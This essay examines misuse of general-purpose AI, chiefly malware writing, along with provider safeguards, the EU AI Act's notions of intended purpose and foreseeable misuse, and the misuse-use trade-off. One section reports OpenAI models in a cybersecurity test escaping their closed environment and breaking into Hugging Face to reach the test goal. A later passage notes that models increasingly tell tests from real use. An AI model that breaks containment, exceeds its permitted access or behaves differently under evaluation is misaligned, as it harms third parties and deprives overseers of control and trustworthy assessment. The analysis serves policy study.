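# Misuse of general-purpose AI beyond its intended purpose: malicious code and the limits of regulating providers

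## General-purpose models, malicious software and the people involved

Misuse of general-purpose AI is the use of an AI model for a harmful purpose that its maker did not intend or plan for. People use the models behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude to translate letters, understand tax forms and write computer programs, but some use them for fraud, harassment or breaking into computers. The best-documented example is writing malicious software. The companies behind the leading models forbid this and take measures to prevent it, but some customers manage it anyway. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research survey by more than 100 experts, found that criminal groups and state-linked attackers were already using general-purpose AI in their operations.

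### What makes a model general-purpose

A spam filter is an AI tool that scores each email so the mail program can decide which folder to put it in. A spammer might study the filter to learn what gets past it, but nobody can use it to write a poem or a virus, because it only produces scores. Bengio and colleagues call this kind of tool narrow AI, and their own examples include programs that rank search results or play chess.

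A general-purpose AI model can competently perform many distinct tasks, and companies can build it into many different products. The European Commission's *Article 3*, which contains the definitions in the European Union's AI Act, includes both properties. The definition applies regardless of how the model reaches the market, so it covers models that people download as well as those they use through a website.

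These models are general because of how developers train them. In the first stage, pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures or sound, and an automatic procedure gradually adjusts its weights (the numbers that determine its output). Developers then refine the model with further examples and feedback on its answers. The model learns to translate a letter or sort a list from the same data, without anyone writing instructions for either task. Because the data include a great deal of program code, it also learns to program.

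A model is also different from the product people see. Bengio and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and software for processing content. A company can therefore build protective measures into the model through training or add them to the surrounding software.

### Malware and ordinary code

Malware is software written to damage, spy on or take control of computers without permission. Familiar kinds include viruses and spyware. Ransomware, another kind, locks a victim's files, usually by encrypting them (scrambling them so that only someone with the key can read them). The attacker then demands money for the key.

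Little of what malicious software does is unique to crime. A backup program also goes through the files on a disk, encrypts them and sends copies to another machine. The same operations become extortion when the owner of the files never agreed to them and somebody else holds the key. Likewise, a remote-support tool and a piece of spyware may both let a person watch a distant screen, but only the support tool has the consent of the person using that computer. Consent and ownership are facts about people, and they leave little or no trace in the code.

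So a model that can write the backup program can also write a good part of the ransomware. Bengio and colleagues write, "Systems that write functional code also help create malware." Some components have a more obvious purpose, such as code that hides from antivirus software, and the same survey lists disguising malicious code among the tasks that AI systems can assist with. But even this code has legitimate uses. Companies pay penetration testers to attack their networks and find vulnerabilities before criminals do, and these testers need realistic tools. Technology that serves both legitimate and harmful ends is usually called dual-use.

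A model that supplies malicious code provides only one part of an attack. The attacker still has to pick a target, find a weakness in its defences, get the software running there and keep access.

### Who can see and control what

Suppose a shop's website has a customer-service chatbot that runs, as is common, on another company's model. A visitor asks the chatbot for code that is later used in an attack on a dentist's office. Four parties are then involved: the company that provides the model, the shop, the visitor and the dentist's office.

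A provider is the company or person that develops a model or system and places it on the market. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, are the providers that come up most often in discussions of misuse. A provider chooses the training data, decides which requests the model should decline and sets the terms for opening an account. It also decides whether to keep the model on its own servers or publish the weights. Once the weights are published, the provider cannot recall the model or monitor how people use it.

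When the provider runs the model itself, every request passes through its machines. Policy and contract determine how much its staff can look at afterwards. By default, OpenAI keeps logs for spotting abuse for up to 30 days when developers connect their products to its models. These logs may contain requests and answers. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes an arrangement in which the company keeps neither the requests nor the answers of eligible customers after processing them, and its staff cannot review them.

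OpenAI acknowledges that this promise makes some serious risks harder to detect, because they "may only become visible across multiple interactions" and its existing safety systems for these customers judge each interaction separately. The company is testing a new system meant to detect patterns across related interactions without breaking the promise. Anthropic has made a different trade-off between privacy and detecting misuse for two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It requires business customers who want them to accept 30 days of data retention, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Even complete logs would record only the conversation, not the dentist's computer or whether the person running the code there has the right to do so.

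The shop is between the provider and the visitor. EU law calls a business in this position a downstream provider if it integrates a model into its own system, and a deployer if it uses an AI system under its own authority other than for personal, non-professional activity. One firm can be both. The shop knows things the provider doesn't, such as what the chatbot is for and perhaps who its customers are. It also writes the chatbot's standing instructions and can limit what the chatbot does.

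The business using a model also affects how precisely the provider can act. OpenAI recommends but does not require that businesses attach an identifier to each person's requests, and it asks them to scramble the name or email address first so that OpenAI does not learn who the person is. When suspicious cybersecurity activity in a business's traffic crosses a set threshold, OpenAI may temporarily withdraw access to the models concerned. If the business has supplied identifiers, OpenAI may cut off only the person responsible, after warnings and human review. If it hasn't, OpenAI cannot tell the business's users apart, and the whole organisation may lose access.

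The visitor is the user, meaning anyone who gives a model instructions. Companies and laws define the term differently. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies it to everybody who submits anything to its products, including businesses and their customers. Anthropic's document for training Claude, however, separates "operators", who build on its platform, from the users who talk to what they have built. The EU AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes a person who uses a chatbot for private reasons. The user is normally the only one of the four who knows what the code is for. The user also decides what to do with it afterwards, and can take a refused request to another model.

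The dentist, who is the victim, sees the least of anyone involved. A victim of malware typically has no account with the provider and has not agreed to its terms. The dentist sees only locked files, which may not reveal that a model helped to write the program that locked them. The dentist controls whether the office keeps backups and installs security updates, but these measures defend against malware of any origin.

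The user of a general-purpose model knows what they are using it for, but the provider controls the model. A business between them may know a little about both the purpose and the model.

### The layers of safeguard

A safeguard is a measure meant to stop harmful use. Providers generally combine several kinds:

- A usage policy sets out what users may not do; Anthropic, for instance, forbids them to create or distribute malware or ransomware, and permits security testing that the owner of a system has authorised.
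- Trained refusal is a habit of declining harmful requests that the provider instils during training, partly by practising on attempts to trick the model.
- Filters are separate programs that check requests on the way in and answers on the way out, and block those that look harmful.
- Account monitoring searches a user's activity for signs of misuse, so that the provider can warn, restrict or ban the person behind it.
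- Limits on access reserve the most sensitive capabilities for customers who have passed a check, as in the programme behind OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access*, which asks security professionals for identification and an account of their work.

These safeguards depend on different things. A usage policy gives the provider grounds for closing an account, but a criminal has no particular reason to respect it. Trained refusal is part of the model's weights, so it stays with the model until someone with a downloaded copy alters it. Monitoring works only where the provider can observe the traffic.

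Refusal also requires judgement, and the model has little besides the conversation to base it on. Among the mistakes Anthropic wants Claude to avoid are helping a person who has clearly shown an intention to harm others and refusing a reasonable request because of some very unlikely harm. The second mistake occurs, for example, when someone asks an innocent question about computer security and gets a lecture. Filters also block reasonable requests, and Anthropic tells its users that a block does not in itself mean they have violated the policy. Because no layer is reliable alone, Bengio and colleagues describe combining them, an approach called "defence-in-depth", so that one may catch what another misses.

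### Misuse and a model's own behaviour

In all these cases, a person wants the harmful result and uses the model to cause it. AI systems can also cause harm that nobody intended. Bengio and colleagues call the first kind malicious use and the second malfunction, where the system fails to operate as its developer or user intended.

A much-publicised break-in in July 2026 was a case of unwanted model behaviour rather than misuse, although it looks like hacking. Fatimah (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, reported that OpenAI was testing its models' cybersecurity skills in a closed environment when they found a way onto the open internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, to try to achieve the test's goal. OpenAI had set the models a task but had not told them to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI needed to contain the models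 better. A usage policy or a ban would not have helped, since there was no malicious customer to bind or exclude. The boundary can blur, for example if a criminal uses an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks with little supervision) and it goes further than the criminal wanted, but misuse still starts with somebody's harmful intention.

### What the maker can know

OpenAI once tried to learn in advance how its models would be used. The change history in its *Usage policies* (2026) records a review process for applications that developers built on its models. In October 2022 the company stopped making developers wait for approval if they complied with its policies. On 9 November 2022 it dropped the requirement to register applications and turned to a mixture of automated and manual monitoring. ChatGPT came out three weeks later, and it is hard to imagine the old procedure surviving the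 growth in use that followed. Bengio and colleagues estimate that by early 2026 almost a billion people were using general-purpose AI in their daily lives.

As a reason for revising its rules, OpenAI now writes in the same policies that "people are using our systems in new ways every day." Bengio and colleagues make the more general point that developers typically cannot foresee and test every way people might use a system that may encounter a very large range of situations.

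Lawmakers have an obvious reason to start with providers, which are few compared with their users and hold most of the controls. But the person who knows what a model is being used for is someone else, whom the provider may be unable to identify. If providers cannot know every use of their models, it is unclear how much rules addressed to them can achieve.

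## Intended purpose and foreseeable misuse

Article 3 of the EU's AI Act defines "intended purpose" as the use a provider intends for its AI system, and "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as the ways people can be expected to use the system outside that purpose. Both terms apply to AI systems such as ChatGPT rather than the models inside them.

In the text that the European Commission publishes, the intended purpose includes both what the provider means the system to do and the particular circumstances in which people are meant to use it. Under the definition, these are found in the instructions for use, promotional or sales materials and statements, and the technical documentation. An engineer's private hopes for the system are irrelevant and, on the face of the text, so are the customer's wishes.

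Reasonably foreseeable misuse is use of an AI system that is "not in accordance with its intended purpose" but could follow from "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour" or from the way the system interacts with other systems, whether or not those use AI. The term does not imply blame. A busy doctor who relies too heavily on a diagnostic tool may be misusing it in this sense, just as a fraudster misuses a chatbot.

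Other articles of the Act, chiefly those on high-risk systems, use these two definitions, which forbid nothing by themselves. A system is high-risk if it serves as a safety component in certain regulated products, or if it is meant for one of the sensitive uses the Act lists, such as selecting job applicants or scoring credit. Most of the Act's heavier obligations fall on the providers of such systems, so a provider's obligations depend largely on what its system is for.

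### The product-safety inheritance

The concepts of intended purpose and foreseeable misuse both predate chatbots. Boine and Rolnick (2023), in *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act*, trace intended purpose to European product-safety and consumer law, where the same object can face different requirements depending on its use. For example, manufacturers of geotextile, a permeable fabric that builders lay in the ground for reinforcement or drainage, follow one European standard if they sell it for roads and another if they sell it for dams. Whether a product is good enough can also depend on its purpose. Boine and Rolnick describe a French court that cancelled the sale of a pony after six months because the animal, though fine for most buyers, was two centimetres too tall for the competitions it was meant to enter.

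Product-safety law makes makers responsible for the uses they can expect, as well as the uses they state. Otherwise, they could avoid most responsibility by stating a narrow purpose. People stand on chairs to change light bulbs, for example, even if the label says that the chair is for sitting. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/988* (2023), the general law on consumer products, the design should make a product safe for its "intended and foreseeable use", and warnings and instructions should deal with any remaining risk. The regulation also covers tools made exclusively for professionals that later reach consumers, so their makers cannot rely on the original label.

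People who stand on chairs do not want to fall and are usually the ones who get hurt, whereas a person who writes ransomware intends to harm a stranger. Article 3(13) is worded broadly enough to cover both, since crime is human behaviour and some of it is easy to predict. But the differences in intent and in who gets hurt explain some of the difficulty in applying the concept of foreseeable misuse to malware.

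### Intended, forbidden, foreseen and foreseeable

People arguing about whether a provider is responsible for a misuse often conflate four questions: whether the provider intended the use, whether it forbade the use, whether it foresaw the use, and whether it should have foreseen it.

The provider's documents are the evidence of a product's intended purpose. Its terms of service, which are a contract with the customer, may prohibit certain uses, but a prohibition does not settle what the product is for. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), merely excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service has no effect if the provider's examples or product positioning promote those uses. Any limits have to be clear, concrete and consistent across all the materials.

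Risk assessments, test results and abuse reports show which misuses a provider actually foresaw, and so do the prohibitions in its usage policy. Anthropic's policy forbids people to create malware or ransomware, which shows that the company had considered that they might. The same prohibition can therefore help to show that a provider did not intend a use, while also proving that it foresaw it.

Under the objective standard in Article 3(13), whether a provider should have foreseen a use depends on what a competent company in its position would have known from published research, earlier incidents and the abilities of its own system. Without this standard, a company that never tested its product or read its abuse reports could truthfully plead ignorance. The definition is less clear about an abuse that a provider's staff discover but no outsider would have guessed, because it does not mention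 actual knowledge. Even so, a regulator who read a staff memo describing the abuse would be very unlikely to treat it as unforeseeable. Courts hearing claims for damages also consider foreseeability, but they apply their own tests.

The four answers can differ in harmless cases too. Boine and Rolnick note that people could use GPT-4 to play chess, although OpenAI had not intentionally trained it to. It probably learned the game from descriptions of matches in its training data, so nobody had to intend this use, and there was no reason to forbid it.

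### Foreseeing malware and foreseeing an attack

Malware is a highly foreseeable misuse of general-purpose AI. In 2023 Boine and Rolnick already included it in a table of potential harms from general-purpose systems, alongside libel, deepfakes and harmful advice. Any company that now sells a model able to write programs should foresee that somebody will ask it for a malicious one.

The provider could predict that some user would seek malicious code, but not the particular program, victim or way into the network involved in the attack on the dentist's office. Whether the attack was foreseeable therefore depends on how specifically one describes it. Any such attack is foreseeable if the description is as broad as "someone uses software to hurt someone", but none is foreseeable in every detail. Investigators know those details after an attack, so they may be tempted to think that the provider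 could have known them beforehand.

A provider's legal duty to prevent misuse seems workable only if it applies to a named category of misuse that is narrow enough to test for. If the duty applied to each individual attack, the provider would have to stop every attack to comply, so the duty would amount to a guarantee. If it applied to harm in general, the provider would not know how to comply. For a category such as ransomware, a provider can measure how often its system helps with requests, compare its safeguards with those of its competitors, and fix the failures that people report, all without knowing the details of any individual attack.

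EU legislators have written a duty at this level for a different harm. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (July 2026), which amends the AI Act, bans certain systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, according to *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, a summary by the law firm Cooley. By Cooley's account, it applies to a provider if generating such material is the system's intended purpose. It also applies if the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards and such material is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome that needs no significant technical modification.

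A provider must therefore be able to justify its safeguards even if it never intended its system to produce the images. According to the regulation's preamble, the safeguards must take account of known and reasonably foreseeable misuse, including foreseeable circumvention. They are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. The provider must also correct misuse that it observes or that others report. It need not foresee whose picture a user will upload, and the word "reproducible" suggests that one isolated output is not enough to establish a breach.

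Legislators could apply the same structure to malware, but providers would have to give up more useful functions to comply. An image generator loses little of its value if it refuses to make realistic sexual pictures of identifiable people, whereas backup software does much of what ransomware does. Legislators have not tried this so far. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, lists nine prohibited practices, and writing malware is not one of them. The law instead addresses the problem through separate duties on providers of the most capable models.

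Choosing a category does not settle how much risk may remain. The Act's rules for high-risk systems partly answer this question. Under Article 9, a provider must evaluate and reduce the risks of intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, and must judge the residual risk to be acceptable. The provider's instructions must warn of foreseeable circumstances that may lead to harm. According to the preamble, providers do not have to train a system further to deal with each foreseeable misuse, though it encourages them to consider doing so.

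Safety engineers have long reduced risks until any further reduction would take resources grossly out of proportion to its benefit, a rule usually phrased as "as low as reasonably practicable". If one reads the Act this way, misuse that gets past a provider's safeguards does not prove that the provider broke the law. Compliance would depend on whether the provider did what a competent peer would have done with the methods available at the time, and the standard would rise as those methods improve.

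This is a sensible way to read open-ended words like "appropriate" and "acceptable", and it would suit a category such as malware better than asking which particular attack the provider should have predicted. Its weaknesses are that the Act contains no figures for acceptable risk and that engineers developed the approach largely for hazards that do not adapt to safeguards. The residual risk from a saw with a guard stays roughly the same from year to year, whereas criminals look for the gaps a filter leaves.

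### Stating a purpose for a general-purpose system

The scheme assumes that a provider can state what its system is for. Boine and Rolnick argue that this assumption fails for general-purpose systems, and they compare the late addition of rules for them to fitting a square peg into a round hole. They were writing about the June 2023 draft, before legislators settled the final chapter on general-purpose models, but the definition of intended purpose they criticise is now in force.

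They argue that the Commission's original 2021 proposal reflected a debate about narrow statistical tools, such as software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. The developer knows the tool's purpose from the start and can choose data and accuracy targets to match. Several requirements for high-risk systems depend on knowing the purpose first. For instance, the training data must have suitable statistical properties for the people on whom the system will be used. The provider must also reduce risks through design, which is difficult if the use becomes known only after the design is finished.

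A provider of a general-purpose system cannot comply with the rules for high-risk uses even if it is willing. It does not know which high-risk settings its customers will choose, and building a separate version with separate data for each would defeat the purpose of a general system. A geotextile manufacturer has two standards to consider, whereas OpenAI would have to consider thousands of possible uses. Customers would also struggle to comply, because they would need access to the training data and detailed technical information, and in most cases would have to train the model further. Boine and Rolnick point out that many high-risk users are schools, courts and local authorities, which rarely have the means. They expect some customers to ignore the rules and others to avoid high-risk uses altogether.

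In November 2021, the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, proposed text under which general-purpose systems would not count as having an intended purpose. The final Act instead defines a general-purpose AI system by its capability to serve a variety of purposes, and keeps the general definition of intended purpose.

Some lawyers think the existing wording is adequate, because permitting a use is different from intending it. In CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's 'Intended Purpose' Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden*, Dessislava Savova of the law firm Clifford Chance says providers can argue that not preventing a high-risk use does not mean they designed their system for it. The argument fails if their own documentation refers to such uses. The article also says regulators might reply that a provider that includes a high-risk application in its acceptable-use policy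 has arguably acknowledged it as one of the system's functions. Another provision of the Act, on how authorities cooperate in supervision, applies to general-purpose systems with even a single possible high-risk use, which may help the regulators' case.

DLA Piper (2026), another law firm, goes further and argues that the user, rather than the provider, defines the intended purpose of a tool like ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot, because the user decides what to do with it. This conflicts with the wording of Article 3(12), which refers to the provider's intention and documents. The firm may still reach the right result in many cases, since a user who gives a system a high-risk purpose can become its provider, and the user's own statements would then be the relevant ones.

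The Commission's draft guidelines are much stricter. If a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently limit it or exclude high-risk uses, its intended purpose will include those uses, especially where they are feasible and foreseeable. I think there is good reason for this, since under Savova's reading a company that advertises a product for everything could have fewer obligations than one that honestly advertises it for sorting job applications. The drawback is that almost any widely advertised chatbot becomes high-risk unless its provider carefully says otherwise.

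CEE Legal Matters reports that some providers are already adding such exclusions to their licences. The guidelines are not binding and were still out for consultation in May 2026. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the point.

### When a user changes the purpose

Some customers will put a system to high-risk uses that its provider has excluded, and Article 25 then moves the provider's duties to them. Under the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 25*, a deployer or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose one, in a way that makes it high-risk. It also becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies one. The original company then stops being the provider of that specific system.

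Similarly, under the 2023 regulation on consumer product safety, a business that substantially modifies a product takes on the manufacturer's obligations, though only for the modified part if the rest is unaffected. The AI Act goes further, because a new purpose is enough even if the product is unchanged. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) divides the supply chain into model providers, fine-tuners (who train a model further), integrators and deployers. Under Article 25, a deployer can take on a provider's duties without doing any of the technical work of the other three.

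Hacker and Holweg argue in *The regulation of fine-tuning* that a model's provider generally should not be held responsible for risks that arise solely from a customer's context, unless, for example, it failed to warn about known limitations. They propose that the provider test the basic model under general conditions and the customer test the adapted version in the setting where it will be used, a division that fits what each party can know.

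However, the customer needs help to meet its share of the obligations. Article 25 requires the original provider to supply technical documentation, information about known limitations and failures, and targeted access for testing. But this duty does not apply if the provider has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A customer that ignores such a ban therefore takes on all the obligations and loses its right to the information it needs to meet them. This makes sense as a deterrent, but Boine and Rolnick's practical objection still applies in these cases.

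### Four users

An employer might screen CVs with a chatbot whose terms forbid it. The Commission lists CV-sorting software for recruitment among its high-risk examples, and the ban shows that the provider foresaw this use. If the provider's advertising is consistent with its terms, the use is outside the intended purpose, and the employer probably becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The relevant rules apply from 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026.

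An employer who uses a general-purpose AI system to sort job applicants probably takes on the provider's duties under Article 25, but the text is not clear. The intended purpose is the one described in the original provider's documents, and an employer who ignores those documents does not change them. The use could therefore count only as foreseeable misuse, but then nobody would have the provider's duties for a system that is in fact sorting applicants, which is hard to reconcile with the purpose of Article 25. The lawyers in CEE Legal Matters assume that the duties do move, and Barry Scannell of William Fry calls the provisions a potential "massive time bomb". A single employee might start screening CVs without the management's knowledge, and the company could face a fine of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI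 Act* (2026), a report by the think tank CERRE, notes that the Commission is preparing guidelines on these responsibilities.

A security tester who writes attack code with the owner's permission may be using a model as its provider intended. Anthropic permits authorised testing, and OpenAI runs an access programme for security professionals. If another provider banned all attack code, the same lawful work would be misuse of its product under Article 3(13). Whether a use counts as misuse therefore depends on the provider's documentation rather than on whether the act is wrong. Legislators can expressly allow for testing. The preamble to the new ban on abuse imagery, for example, protects legitimate testing of whether a system complies.

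The criminal who writes ransomware is the clearest misuser of the four and the one these provisions affect least. The provider did not intend this kind of use, but foresaw it and prohibited it. However, Article 9 requires only providers of high-risk systems to manage foreseeable misuse. The high-risk list covers fields such as hiring, education and credit, and an ordinary chatbot does not become high-risk because somebody uses its code for extortion. Article 25 therefore does not transfer the provider's duties to the criminal either, and a criminal would be unlikely to file the technical documentation if it did.

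The novice is closer to the person on the chair. Suppose a student asks a chatbot for a program that encrypts files, to see how encryption works, and runs it on a shared family computer without keeping the key. Providers advertise their chatbots for learning to program, so this may be an accident within the intended purpose rather than misuse. If the provider's terms forbid such code, it is misuse, and very foreseeable. The student is not a deployer, because the activity is personal and non-professional. For deployers, the preamble to the ban on abuse imagery treats accidents similarly, excluding accidental generation from the prohibition on use.

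Traditional product safety measures, such as warnings, still work for the student. A warning to try the program on a copy and keep the key would probably have saved the family's photographs. A ransomware writer would learn nothing from that warning, because he already knows that owners can't recover their files without the key.

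## Why a general capability cannot be limited to approved uses

A warning will not stop a ransomware writer, so a provider might try to change the model instead, keeping its ability to program and removing its ability to write malicious programs. The argument that no provider can do this reliably has four premises:

1. The same knowledge serves attack and defence.
2. What makes a request harmful often lies in the user's purpose, which the text need not reveal.
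3. A harmful project can consist largely of steps that are harmless alone.
4. Nobody can list in advance all the uses of a system that takes open-ended instructions.

A network administrator and an intruder who has already got into a company's network might both ask a chatbot, in the same words, for the same script (a short program) that lists every account on the network. The administrator would use the list to close the accounts of people who have left, while the intruder would use it to decide which account to take over next.

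### Attack and defence

A network administrator has to know which accounts exist to protect them, and an intruder needs the same information to take them over. Knowledge of the network is dual-use because both of them need all of it.

More advanced skills can also serve both legitimate and malicious uses. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that is unusually good at computer security. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, write that the company did not explicitly train it for this. General improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently made the model better at both repairing and exploiting vulnerabilities.

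Still, a model can for a while be far better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them. A month earlier, Anthropic had described another of its models, Claude Opus 4.6, this way. When researchers had it try to turn flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw), it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. A provider might hope to sell a model like that, which helps defenders and is nearly useless for attacks.

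But Anthropic had not designed this gap, and it did not last. When the researchers repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working exploits. A model that could not write exploits would also be less useful to defenders. Anthropic's own bug-finding runs, for example, end in a report with a demonstration exploit, which helps show that the flaw is real.

Attackers and defenders may not benefit equally from a dual-use capability. Carlini and colleagues recall the arrival of fuzzers, programs that feed software huge amounts of random input to see what breaks. Fuzzers did help attackers, as people had feared, but they are now a standard tool for securing important software. Anthropic expects language models to follow the same course, though attackers may be ahead at first. The company has a commercial interest in this forecast, but the precedent is real. When Anthropic announced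 the model, more than 99 percent of the vulnerabilities found with it were still unpatched, and only selected companies and open-source developers received access.

### What the request leaves out

The request for the account script does not say who owns the network or whether the owner has agreed. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) gives the blunter example of someone asking for the most effective ways to hack a particular network. A criminal might ask this, but so might a security professional looking for weaknesses to fix. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* makes the same point about the request "find vulnerabilities in my code". Anyone can type the word "my", which is the only sign of permission in that request.

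In *AI safety is not a model property*, a 2024 essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that, with a few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without specifying where and how people will use it. Their main example is phishing, in which criminals send deceptive messages to get people to open a harmful file or web page. The email may only mention an urgent deadline and ask the recipient to look at an attachment. The harmful part is the attachment, which the model never receives. To reliably refuse to write phishing emails, a model would therefore have to refuse to write any emails.

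One exception is material that is harmful whatever anyone does with it, such as sexual images of children. They originally included intimate images made without the subject's consent, but withdrew the example after a reader pointed out that a model cannot detect whether the subject consented. They still think refusing all nude images is acceptable, whereas refusing all emails is not. So a provider can sometimes justify a refusal even when the model can't distinguish good requests from bad ones, if the good requests it refuses matter little enough.

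Greater intelligence helps a model recognize misuse only if the conversation contains clues, and an intruder has good reason to leave them out. A human expert who received only the sentence about the account script would not know who had sent it either. Another reader objected that companies can hardly advertise models as intelligent as people and also excuse them for failing to see what a person is up to. This objection is serious, because models may well get better at noticing suspicious requests, but they would still need more information than that one sentence provides.

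A provider can get some of that information elsewhere. Narayanan and Kapoor think it is much easier to judge an account after hundreds of requests than to judge each request as it arrives, especially if investigators can compare the account's activity with a real attack. OpenAI takes a different approach with its access programme for security work, which it intends for systems that the user owns, operates or has explicit permission to test. That authority over the system is what distinguishes the administrator from the intruder. Verified access of this kind restricts who may use a capability but does not change the capability.

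Reviewing all of an account's activity is also the best way to address harmful projects made up of harmless steps, but it is only a partial solution because legitimate projects contain the same steps.

### Abilities nobody predicted and uses nobody listed

An accountant might also want the account script, to check how many software licences the company is paying for. The provider doesn't need to have planned for accountants, because the model accepts any instruction a person can type.

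*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022), a paper from Anthropic, described the problem before ChatGPT existed. A model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, falls smoothly and predictably as developers increase its size, training data and computing power, but particular abilities can appear much more suddenly. Versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters (weights) added three-digit numbers correctly less than 1 percent of the time. The version with 13 billion was correct 8 percent of the time, and the largest, with 175 billion, 80 percent. The paper compares this to the weather, where the average for a season is easier to predict than a particular day.

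They also had language models predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend, a task nobody had built the models for. The largest model was right 63 percent of the time, compared with 66 percent for COMPAS, a program made for the purpose, and it showed similar or worse racial bias. The researchers wanted to show that a model could acquire a questionable ability without anyone intending it or noticing. They did not think language models should be used to make such predictions.

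The most relevant example for approved uses is *AI Dungeon*, a fantasy role-playing game built on an adapted version of GPT-3. Players found that they could get the game to discuss any topic, because adapting GPT-3 for a single purpose had not removed its other abilities.

Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that these sudden jumps could be an illusion produced by the choice of score. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, summarises their argument. A test that accepts only exact answers gives no credit for getting most of the digits right. Suppose three models of increasing size get each digit of a three-digit answer right 20, 43 and 93 percent of the time. If the digits are independent, the chance of getting the whole answer right is the cube of these figures, or about 0.8, 8 and 80 percent. This looks like GPT-3's leap, although the underlying skill improved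 much more gradually.

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), another survey, disputes that the jumps disappear, because they persist on some tasks, including modular arithmetic and translation into phonetic symbols. For malware, the all-or-nothing score is often the relevant one, because a program with 90 percent of its lines correct may not run at all. An attacker could therefore get little from a model until it suddenly became useful.

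Forecasts of particular abilities were also unreliable. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalysed existing data in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* and found that performance closely followed a linear scaling law in only 39 percent of cases. Apparently harmless changes to an experiment could completely change the trend.

A newer method does much better. The difficulty is that small models score close to zero on hard tests, which leaves a forecaster with no trend to extend. van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, therefore gave the models hints, such as part of a worked solution. Small models then scored above zero, and their accuracy rose smoothly as the hints grew. The researchers fitted one S-shaped curve to scale and hints together, which in its simplest form is

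accuracy = σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃)

Here C is the model's scale, H is the amount of help, the three βs are estimated from the data, and σ is a function that converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. To predict how well a larger model will do without help, the forecaster enters its scale and sets H to zero. On three benchmarks of mathematics and expert knowledge, this method reduced the median error from 21 percentage points to 4.3.

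A provider might use such a method to predict a dangerous skill, but only if somebody has already written a test for it, and usually worked solutions too. The method cannot identify tasks that nobody has thought of. Even having a test may not be enough, because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which Bengio and colleagues say could allow dangerous capabilities to go undetected before release. The fourth premise therefore holds whether or not abilities improve in sudden jumps, because people would still find uses that nobody had measured.

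Usage policies list harmful uses, and a provider can train and test a model against each category on the list. But such a list permits any use the provider did not foresee, including harmful ones. A list of approved uses would avoid this problem, but the model would have to refuse everyone whose work the provider did not think of, and it would no longer be general-purpose.

### The misuse-use trade-off

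If the four premises are right, a provider cannot keep a capability available for every approved use and unavailable for all others. It might still be worth stopping some intruders at the cost of annoying some administrators. Anderljung and Hazell, then both at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, call this the Misuse-Use Tradeoff and suggest estimating it with two ratios:

Value ratio = (number of misuses ÷ number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average value of a use)

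Targetedness ratio = (share of misuses caught ÷ share of legitimate uses caught) × (average effect on misuses ÷ average effect on uses)

Multiplying the two gives, in effect, the harm a restriction prevents divided by the value it destroys, so a result above 1 favours the restriction. (At one point the paper's prose defines targetedness the other way up, but its equation and its later remarks about "high" targetedness fit only this version.)

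Suppose, hypothetically, that the account script has one intruder for every thousand legitimate users, and each intruder does 200 times as much harm as each legitimate user gains in benefit. The value ratio is then 0.2. If the model refuses everyone, and a refusal prevents all of the harm or benefit, the targetedness ratio is 1. The product of the two ratios is 0.2, so the refusals destroy benefits worth five times the harm they prevent. If the provider instead finds a check that stops half of the intruders and only 2 percent of the legitimate users, targetedness rises to 25 and the product to 5, so the restriction is clearly worthwhile.

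The result depends heavily on whether refusing an intruder stops him. Listing accounts is a routine administrative task, and an intruder who can do it without the model loses only a little time when refused. In that case, even an accurate check does little to reduce misuse. Nobody has good figures for most of these quantities, so the ratios are more useful for showing what a decision depends on than for calculating an answer.

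Anderljung and Hazell generally prefer later measures, such as blocking harmful messages or punishing offenders, to restricting capabilities, because by then people know more about what the user did. They consider restrictions justified if other measures are insufficient, the potential harm is high and the capability can be restricted in a targeted way. One of their examples is a drug-discovery program that two researchers used in 2021 to generate more than 40,000 toxic molecules in a few hours. Defending everyone against chemical weapons is very difficult, and a provider that hosts such a program could block outputs above a certain toxicity while approving exceptions for legitimate research.

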